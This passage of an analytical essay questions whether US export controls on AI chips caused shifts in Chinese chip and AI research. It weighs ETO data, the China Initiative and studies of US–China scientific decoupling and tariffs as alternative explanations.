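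The data don't show that export controls caused China's lead in chip research. They combine six years, about four fifths of which came before the controls on AI chips began in October 2022, and China could already have had the same lead in 2018. To show an effect, ETO would have to compare the growth of Chinese chip research before and after the controls, ideally alongside growth in similar subjects that the controls didn't affect. Even this comparison would be hard to interpret, because the United States had restricted Huawei and other Chinese companies earlier, and Beijing had been putting large sums into chips through programmes such as Made in China 2025.

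ETO reports that most recent growth in chip research came from China and India, while output shrank in most other countries. India faced no comparable controls, so China's growth alone doesn't show that export controls caused it. The articles also cover much more than AI chips, and several of the most cited concern materials such as graphene. Companies do much of the work on advanced chips in secret or publish it only as patents, which ETO left out along with articles that lack English abstracts. Huawei's most important work on AI chips would therefore hardly appear.

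### Limits on collaboration with American researchers

Cao and colleagues' finding about lost partners suggests another explanation, unrelated to chips, for any change in Chinese research. In November 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, officially to stop economic espionage. Many of its cases concerned researchers who had not disclosed Chinese affiliations or income, and it made American scientists wary of working with colleagues in China. The department ended the programme in early 2022.

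Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Isolation?*, estimated the effect of American measures on Chinese scientists. They compared researchers in China who had often written papers with Americans but never with Europeans to those who had often written with Europeans but never with Americans. The measures directly affected only the first group. After 2018 the first group's citations fell by 6% relative to the second group's, and its papers in leading journals fell by about 9%. The total number of papers fell only slightly. The losses were largest for the most productive researchers and in fields that Americans dominated.

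Aghion and colleagues also roughly estimated that the drop in joint papers with Americans reduced China's output in leading journals by about 20%, but its total output by only 4%. The 20% is hard to reconcile with a 9% loss among the researchers most affected. The difference may arise partly because the 9% leaves out scientists who worked with both Americans and Europeans, and partly because the national estimate starts from the whole decline in joint papers after 2018, some of which the pandemic may have caused. The estimates for individual researchers are more reliable.

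The study covers all the sciences and did not measure changes of topic, but lost partnerships could easily have affected what AI researchers studied. For example, a researcher in Shanghai who trained large models on an American co-author's cluster might switch to compressing small models when the partnership ends. This would look like a response to chip controls, although the cause was a policy on collaboration. But the China Initiative was over before the third quarter of 2022, so any completed change would already be part of Jin and colleagues' baseline. Lost partnerships would affect their result only if researchers were still adjusting afterwards, which is possible because projects and partnerships last for years.

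Chinese science was also moving away from American science before the programme began. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) found that after 2016 the share of Chinese papers' references that went to American work fell by 4–7%, and by 10–12% for references to recent work, using citations of British research as the comparison. Chinese scientists who had relied heavily on American work did not publish significantly fewer papers than those who had relied on British work. This is compatible with the results of Aghion and colleagues, who found larger losses in the quality of papers than in their number.

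Tariffs seem to have had a similar effect on companies. In *The Impact of the US–China Trade War on Chinese Innovation*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) found that Chinese firms more exposed to US tariffs filed fewer patents, and that the wording of their patents became less like that of American ones. Changes in the direction of Chinese innovation were already affecting exports by 2021, the year before the first controls on AI chips.
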